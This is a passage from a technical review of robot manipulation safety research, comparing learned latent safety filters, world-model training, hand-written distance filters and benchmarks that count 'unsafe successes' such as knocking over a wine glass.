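Like ShieldVLA's gate, a latent safety filter averages over an action's possible outcomes, so it can approve a direct reach that breaks the glass 10% of the time. Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, replace the average with the worst outcome that is still plausible. Their method, LUCID, trains the filter against an opponent, a second network that shifts the world model's predictions towards failure:

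V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max_a min_f E[V(z′)]}

Here z′ is the next latent state and f is the shifted prediction it comes from. The robot picks the best action, assuming the opponent will then choose the worst permitted f.

Seo and Bajcsy use conformal prediction to set two limits that keep the opponent realistic. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the shifted prediction and the original may not exceed a set value, the *radius*, and the shifted prediction must not lead to latent states unlike those in the training data. For each held-out recording, they find the largest gap between what the model predicted and what happened, then choose a radius that should cover a new recording with high probability (99% in their first tests).

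The mug example shows why the radius matters. Treat each reach as a single step and ask how far the opponent can raise the probability of breakage:

| Radius | Direct reach, truly 10% | Detour, truly 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49.5% | 22% |
| 1 | 69% | 36% |
| 2 | 95% | 58% |

With margins of +1 for an intact glass and −1 for a broken one, the filter blocks any action whose assumed chance of breaking the glass is 50% or more. With a radius of 1, it blocks the direct reach and allows the detour. With a radius of 0.5 it allows both, and with a radius of 2 it blocks both, so the robot never fetches the mug.

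Seo and Bajcsy found the same pattern with a simulated car that a hidden disturbance pushed off course. At the calibrated radius, the filter wrongly flagged 2% of safe states and missed 7% of unsafe ones. Halving the radius raised the misses to 27%, and doubling it raised the false alarms to 73%.

Their main comparison used a simulated arm that had to tilt one block so that a second block slid off it onto a third. The sliding block's weight, friction and bounciness varied, and the robot could not observe them. Each filter protected two policies, one trained by reinforcement learning and one by imitation, for 2,000 runs each.

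| Filter | Reinforcement: success | Reinforcement: failure | Imitation: success | Imitation: failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 54% | 55% | 42% |
| Nominal (average outcome) | 45% | 54% | 56% | 40% |
| Worst of several samples | 46% | 50% | 46% | 48% |
| Tail risk, worst 10% | 39% | 48% | 13% | 19% |
| LUCID without the familiarity limit | 0% | 43% | 0% | 11% |
| LUCID | 73% | 19% | 63% | 24% |

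The nominal filter was almost useless. Sampling did little better, probably because a few samples seldom include the rare bad outcome. The opponent searches for that outcome directly, but without the familiarity limit it produced impossible accidents, such as the block falling in a way no real block could, and the robot never completed the task. The tail-risk filter failed less often than LUCID with the imitation policy, but only because it stopped most runs from finishing.

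LUCID's caution also leaves more tasks unfinished. The researchers replayed 100 successful human demonstrations under 20 different physics settings. Failures fell from 47% without a filter to 11% with LUCID, but successes only rose from 33% to 34%. The share of replays that neither succeeded nor failed rose from a fifth to more than half. A replayed motion can't adapt after the filter interrupts it, so this test probably overstates how often a policy that can adapt would leave the task unfinished.

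In one test, a real robot arm had to slide a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate without dropping it or turning it over. The team put different tapes on the spatula to vary the friction, imitating oil and wear. LUCID reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13% when it acted as a safety filter. In a separate test, a vision-language-action model (VLA) proposed eight motions at a time, and the robot chose the one with the best predicted outcome. When it used LUCID's pessimistic predictions to choose, the robot succeeded in 70% of 20 trials, up from 35%. Using the nominal predictions brought no improvement over the VLA alone. With so few trials, the gain from the pessimistic predictions could be partly luck.

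The opponent can only exaggerate outcomes that the world model already represents. If no recording showed a glass cracking under a squeeze, LUCID does not guard against that outcome.

### Practising in predicted video

*SafeDojo* uses a world model to train the policy itself. A video generator with 14 billion parameters predicts what the camera would show after each group of eight actions, and the VLA is trained in these predicted videos. One network scores progress on the task. Another, the safety head, estimates the probability of touching an obstacle at each of the next eight steps. Training keeps the average probability over the 16 riskiest steps within a set limit.

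The main advantage is that practice causes no new collisions. For each group of four tasks, the training data contained 750 recorded collisions, all in simulation. One model trained with SafeVLA's method went through 4,282 unsafe episodes. On a real Franka arm, the SafeDojo policy completed 38 of 50 attempts, 35 of them without touching the box in its way. SafeVLA's method completed 20, 18 of them without touching the box.

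The safety estimate can only be as good as the generated video it relies on. The first group of actions starts from a real image, but every later group starts from the model's own output, so small errors can build up over the 30 groups in a 240-step episode. To make the model more tolerant of flawed input, the researchers occasionally froze the preceding frames during training. On generated video, the safety head scored a step with contact higher than a harmless step 97% of the time on the easiest group of tasks and 91% of the time on the longest tasks. When both heads received only predicted future states, without the current state and planned actions, the share of attempts completed without a collision fell from 48% to 36% on the one task tested.

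A safety head that scores well on recorded motions may still be inaccurate on the motions that the policy learns. Training rewards any motion that the head rates as harmless, even if the rating is wrong, so it may steer the policy towards the head's mistakes. On one task the final policy had a predicted cost of 0.10, half the budget of 0.2, yet it hit the obstacle in 28% of test episodes. The two figures measure different things, but those collisions lasted about 31 steps on average, so a perfect safety head would have given many of those episodes a cost close to 1, and the true average may well have exceeded the budget. *SafeDojo* cautions that the predicted cost doesn't establish that the robot meets its limit in use.

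Another limit is that the labels record only whether the robot touched the obstacle, so a light brush against the wine glass counts the same as a blow that shatters it.

### Learned and hand-written constraints compared

*SafeDojo* also tested AEGIS, the hand-written distance filter, on the same starting policy. These figures are averages over 16 simulated tasks with an obstacle near the target.

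| | Starting policy | With AEGIS | Trained with SafeDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collision | 63.9% | 81.5% | 72.8% |
| Task completed | 52.1% | 32.4% | 64.5% |
| Completed without collision | 39.0% | 28.5% | 53.3% |

AEGIS avoided more collisions than SafeDojo but completed half as many tasks. When the researchers moved the obstacles into the arm's path, a layout that SafeDojo had not trained on, AEGIS's lead in collision avoidance widened, to 88.5% against 73.8%. SafeDojo retrains the policy while AEGIS only corrects it, so the comparison doesn't isolate the difference between learned and written rules. AEGIS had also raised task completion when its developers tested it on a different policy, so its effect on task completion depends on the policy it corrects.

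A distance filter needs the position and shape of the glass, and someone to express the harm as a formula. A learned filter needs neither, but it needs labeled recordings that include the harm or come close to it, and sensors that can detect whatever causes the harm. Adding the shape of a second glass to a distance filter protects that glass too. According to Nakamura and colleagues, a latent filter has to learn a new safety value for each new kind of constraint.

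Errors are usually easier to find in a hand-written filter than in a learned predictor. The filter estimates the gap in centimetres, so an engineer can check the estimate with a ruler, and the log shows which object the filter was protecting. However, the filter gives no warning about a hazard that nobody wrote down, such as water carried above a laptop.

A safety value of 0.3 has no unit, so nobody can check it against a measurement in the kitchen. An engineer can sometimes turn the predicted latent states back into images and look for impossible events, such as a car that jumps across the map. Disagreement between networks can also reveal unfamiliar situations while the robot works. It probably wouldn't reveal that a pan is hot or a bottle is full, because networks trained on the same colour images all lack that information and can agree on a wrong answer. An engineer would have to discover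 this problem before deployment, either by adding a sensor or by letting the accident happen in a test.

In the shelf example, a distance rule suits the wine glass because the cameras can see it and the arm doesn't need to touch it. A learned filter is more useful for the cereal box, which the arm must push, and the mug, which may contain coffee. A robot could run both and carry out only the actions that both accept, but it would then reject a safe action whenever either one raised a false alarm.

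## How often current robot policies succeed unsafely

How much a robot needs a safety filter depends on how often it does damage without one. The most widely used benchmarks, such as LIBERO (tabletop tasks) and RoboCasa (kitchen tasks), record only whether the robot completes the task, so they don't distinguish safe successes from *unsafe successes*, in which the robot completes the task but breaks a safety rule.

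OopsieVerse and SafeLIBERO address this with new tasks or added obstacles. In SafeVLA-Bench, Fan and colleagues leave the original tasks unchanged. They record forces, positions and joint torques while a policy runs and score the recording afterwards, so the success rates remain comparable with published ones.

### Eight families of rules

| What the rule limits | Limit |
|---|---|
| Force of the arm against furniture | 200 N |
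| Force of the held object against furniture | 200 N |
| Largest force in any recorded contact | 200 N |
| Movement of a bystander object | 5 mm |
| Tilt of the held object while the robot carries it | 15° |
| Downward slip of the held object | 2 cm |
| Torque in any joint | 87 N·m |
| Contact of the arm with itself | none |

Each rule returns a signed margin. For most rules, this is the limit minus the highest value in the episode. With a limit of 200 newtons, a contact of 201 newtons has a margin of −1 and one of 500 newtons has a margin of −300. An episode counts as safe if no margin is negative, so the two contacts count as equally unsafe.

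To separate them, Fan and colleagues add a severity index. For a broken rule with margin ρ, the severity is

d = min(1, −ρ / Δ)

where Δ is the distance from the limit to a second value that marks a severe violation. For force, the second value is 400 newtons, so Δ is 200. The 201-newton contact has a severity of 1/200, or 0.005. The 500-newton contact would have 1.5, which the formula caps at 1. An episode's severity is that of its worst violation, and a policy's index is the average over all its episodes, with safe ones counting as 0.

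Some tasks require the robot to break a rule. A wine bottle has to tilt by about 60 degrees to go into a rack, so the tilt rule doesn't apply to that task. Fan and colleagues handle these exceptions by giving each task tags, such as "holds an object" or "requires extreme tilt", that switch individual rules on or off.

A rule that is turned off stays off for the whole episode, so damage can go undetected. In one LIBERO task, the robot puts a mug in a microwave and closes the door. The bystander rule is off from the start because closing the door moves part of the scene. If a wine glass stood next to the mug, the arm could knock it over without breaking that rule.

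### What the limits would mean for a wine glass

The 5-millimetre limit is meant to separate touching an object from pushing it. It is much stricter than the 10 centimetres that Ling and colleagues allowed for fragile objects, but looser than the one millimetre in SafeLIBERO's code. Severity reaches its maximum at 10 millimetres, so the index gives the same score to a glass that slides that far and one that falls to the floor.

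The tilt limit is meant to keep the mug's contents from spilling. It applies only to an object that the gripper has lifted more than 5 centimetres, so it doesn't cover the wine glass. Fan and colleagues chose 15 degrees as a cautious proxy for spilling, which is reasonable for a nearly full cup. Toppling a bystander glass would normally violate the displacement rule.

The force limit is the least suitable for fragile objects. It comes from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that limits the force robots working alongside people may exert on different parts of the human body, and it isn't based on tests of glass or crockery. Two hundred newtons is roughly the weight of 20 kilograms, and DamageSim's wine glass is destroyed at a load of 16. Forces from two simulators aren't strictly comparable, but an arm could surely shatter a glass without reaching 200 newtons. Fan and colleagues describe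 their limits as simulator proxies, not certified safety thresholds. They also define a 50-newton limit for fragile held objects but don't use it for their main results.

### Results on tabletops and in kitchens

Fan and colleagues tested 18 policies on LIBERO for 800 episodes each. Fifteen completed more than 90% of their tasks, yet 18 to 28% of their episodes were unsafe. VLA-Adapter had the highest safety rate, 82%, and a success rate of 97.6%.

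In RoboCasa's kitchens, 38 to 56% of successes were unsafe, and more capable policies didn't succeed more safely. GigaWorld-Policy completed 43% of its attempts and Xiaomi-Robotics-1 completed 82%, but about 46% of successes were unsafe for both. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 therefore had almost twice as many unsafe successes per hundred attempts, 38 compared with 20.

Most of the kitchen violations did not involve bystander objects. The robots broke the bystander rule in only 4.7% of the kitchen episodes where it applied. They exceeded the general force limit in 40% of kitchen episodes and tilted a held object too far in 47% of those where the tilt rule applied. On the tabletop, they moved a bystander too far in 9.7% of episodes. The tabletop figure is more informative about the glass beside the mug than the headline rate for kitchens.

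Some violations may come from the task rather than the policy. When the robots moved an item from a drawer to the counter, every successful episode of every policy broke a rule. Fan and colleagues leave open whether the task requires contact that the rules forbid or whether nobody has trained a policy to do it gently.

### How much depends on the limits

Fan and colleagues also scored the same recordings with different limits. The table shows the average share of successes that were unsafe.

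| Limits | Tabletop | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 19.6% | 45.9% |
| Force limit of 100 N | 37.2% | 71.1% |
| Force limit of 500 N | 10.5% | 25.5% |
| Bystander limit of 50 mm | 13.1% | 45.7% |
| Tilt limit of 30° | 18.6% | 41.2% |
| All four limits relaxed, including torque | 2.4% | 19.0% |

The absolute rates depend on how far an object may move before a run counts as unsafe. With the 50-millimetre limit, about a third of the unsafe successes on the tabletop become safe, because the only violation in those runs was moving a bystander object between 5 and 50 millimetres, which a wine glass would usually survive.

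Comparisons between policies are more robust, though less so than the paper suggests. Under six moderate changes to the limits, the best policy stayed the same in 72 of 90 comparisons. But in 33 of the 90, the change didn't affect any policy's score, so the ranking couldn't change. The best policy stayed the same in 39 of the other 57. Raising the force limit to 500 newtons changed which policy was safest in all five sets of tasks.

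Many of the force violations were very short, typically lasting one control step (a twentieth of a second) on the tabletop. Counting only violations that last at least two steps lowers the unsafe share to 10–22% of episodes for the fifteen successful tabletop policies, and to 26–46% of successes in the kitchen. This stricter rule guards against simulator artefacts, but it can also exclude the short, hard knocks that break a glass.

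### Training on the safety labels

Fan and colleagues then used their labels to improve π0.5 on one set of ten tabletop tasks. Of the 1,600 episodes they recorded, 1,577 succeeded, but 202 of those successes were unsafe, almost always because a bystander object had moved more than 5 millimetres. They built 607 pairs of one safe and one unsafe success from the same starting scene. Preference training on these pairs made the policy more likely to act as in the safe episode and less likely to act as in the unsafe one.

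On 200 new starting scenes, the safety rate rose from 85.0% to an average of 90.8% across three training runs (88.5%, 89.5% and 94.5%), while task success fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. Ordinary imitation of randomly chosen safe successes raised safety only to 86.0%, and the best imitation variant reached 88.0%. This fits Tian and colleagues' argument that robots' mistakes are useful training data. The test used the same ten tasks as the training, so it doesn't show that the policy would be safer in a new kitchen.

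### A small test on a real arm

In a hardware pilot, Fan and colleagues had a low-cost SO-101 arm put groceries in a box on a table with other objects. The arm has no calibrated force sensor, so one of the researchers judged from video whether it followed two rules: the other objects must not visibly move, and the held object must not slip or fall.

The arm succeeded in 26 of 40 attempts, and 4 of those 26 successes were unsafe. In all four, the item slipped or dropped too early but still landed in the box, and in one the arm also moved a bystander object. With so few attempts, the true share of successes that are unsafe could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 34%. Bystander objects moved in five attempts, four of which failed, so checking only the successes would have missed most of these disturbances.

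### Demonstrations without collisions

In *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), any safety violation, such as touching a protected object, ends the episode as a failure. No episode can therefore count as an unsafe success. But because the recording stops at the first touch, it can't show whether a glass would have wobbled or smashed.

The benchmark has 75 tasks in five groups:

- grasping objects by a suitable part
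- working alongside a simulated person
- avoiding obstacles on a table
- avoiding a hand that holds an object
- recognising unsafe instructions

Cui and colleagues also released 19,664 collision-free demonstrations for 40 of the tasks. A person specifies a few key gripper positions relative to the target object, and a motion planner computes many different paths through them. This takes 1.8 minutes of human effort per task, compared with 7.4 minutes for steering the robot by hand. People then screen the results.

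Training on collision-free demonstrations made π0.5 much more successful and much less likely to collide. Without further training, it completed 0.7% of its attempts and collided in 76%. After training on demonstrations without obstacles, it completed 19% and collided in 60%. After training on the collision-free demonstrations, it completed 58% at the easiest level of the table task and collided in 2.7%. These figures may not cover exactly the same tasks, but the drop in collisions is too large for that to explain it.

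In the remaining attempts, about 39%, the trained robot neither hit anything nor finished. Cui and colleagues observed arms that halted, wavered until time ran out, or carefully picked up the wrong object. Rearranging the objects raised the collision rate from 2.7% to 6.3%, more than visual noise or a new camera angle did.

More demonstrations helped only a little. In tests with unfamiliar objects in a hand, going from 50 to 500 demonstrations per task cut π0.5's collision rate from 12.7% to 10.0% and raised its success rate from 48.9% to 51.3%. The gain in success is smaller than the variation between training runs. A planner that knew every object's position completed 87% of the tasks without collisions, so most were feasible.

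In a demonstration on a real arm, a policy that was supposed to move a bowl to a plate knocked over a fragile bottle between them. When a distance filter corrected each batch of actions as a whole, the arm went around the bottle.

### Robots that look safe because they do nothing

A third design keeps safety and success separate but checks whether the robot did anything. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 200 household tasks with yes-or-no rules that can depend on the order of events. For example, the robot must put a lid on a container before carrying it.

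Models without training on these tasks seemed safe in 78 to 83% of episodes but completed almost none of the tasks. In half to four fifths of those safe episodes, the robot never touched a relevant object. When it did touch one, it broke a rule in 30 to 54% of episodes. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) avoids counting inaction as safety by dividing violations by opportunities, so a robot gets credit for a stable grasp only if it grasps something. Inaction barely affects the SafeVLA-Bench results because nearly every robot there made contact.

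Peng and colleagues trained four models on 8,000 safe demonstrations, but 6 to 21% of each model's successes were still unsafe, and the models completed only 7.5 to 29.8% of all attempts safely. In the tasks most like fetching the mug, where the robot takes an object out of dense tableware, no model dropped or toppled anything, although some never completed the task safely. The rules didn't penalise sliding a glass or knocking it hard enough to crack.

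Simulated violation rates were a poor guide to real ones. Peng and colleagues ran three of the trained models on a real Franka arm in 12 matched conditions, with 30 attempts in each. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.91 for success rates but only 0.09 for violation rates. A person judged the real attempts by eye and the scenes matched only approximately, which probably accounts for some of the mismatch. Even so, a robot that breaks a rule in 20% of simulated episodes may do so at a very different rate in its owner's kitchen.

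The team also tried writing the safety rule into the instruction, both in training and in use. On tasks where the robot had to close a jar before lifting it, the added rule raised the share of episodes with contact that were safe by 11 to 13 percentage points for all three models. On stacking tasks, it lowered that share by 7 to 8 points for two models and raised it by 2 for the third.

### General-purpose models with written handling rules

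General-purpose AI models can follow much longer instructions than most robot policies, so written rules might work better for them. In *From Reasoning to Action*, Espinola, Zhang and Xiang (October 2026) had six such models control a simulated Franka arm on LIBERO's ten long tasks, without any robot training. The model received two camera images and the arm's position, chose where the gripper should go next, and received new images and the new position after each move.

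Every model received the same written guidance to lift the gripper clear before moving sideways near other objects, and not to "sweep through or push objects unless the task requires it". The guidance also called for handling objects as a person would, by gripping a stable part, keeping the object upright and lowering it close to the surface before letting go.

GPT-6 Astra did best, completing 44 of 100 attempts, and Gemini-4 Argon completed 43. The best specialised policy in SafeVLA-Bench completed 96% of the same set of tasks. None of the 180 attempts to put two mugs on two plates succeeded.

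Espinola and colleagues scored only success, not collisions, displaced objects or force, and they didn't run the models without the handling rules for comparison. The results therefore don't show whether the models followed the rules or whether the rules helped. In one published example, the arm knocked a basket onto its side, and the model then gave up.

A model that tried to follow the instruction might also have failed because the gripper moved, on average, only about two thirds of the commanded distance. A commanded 10-centimetre lift to clear the wine glass would typically raise the gripper only 6 or 7 centimetres. The updated position would show the shortfall only after the move, so the model would have to check it before moving the gripper sideways. SafeVLA-Bench already has rules for these ten tasks, so a rerun that logged forces and object positions could show how often the models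 disturb bystander objects.
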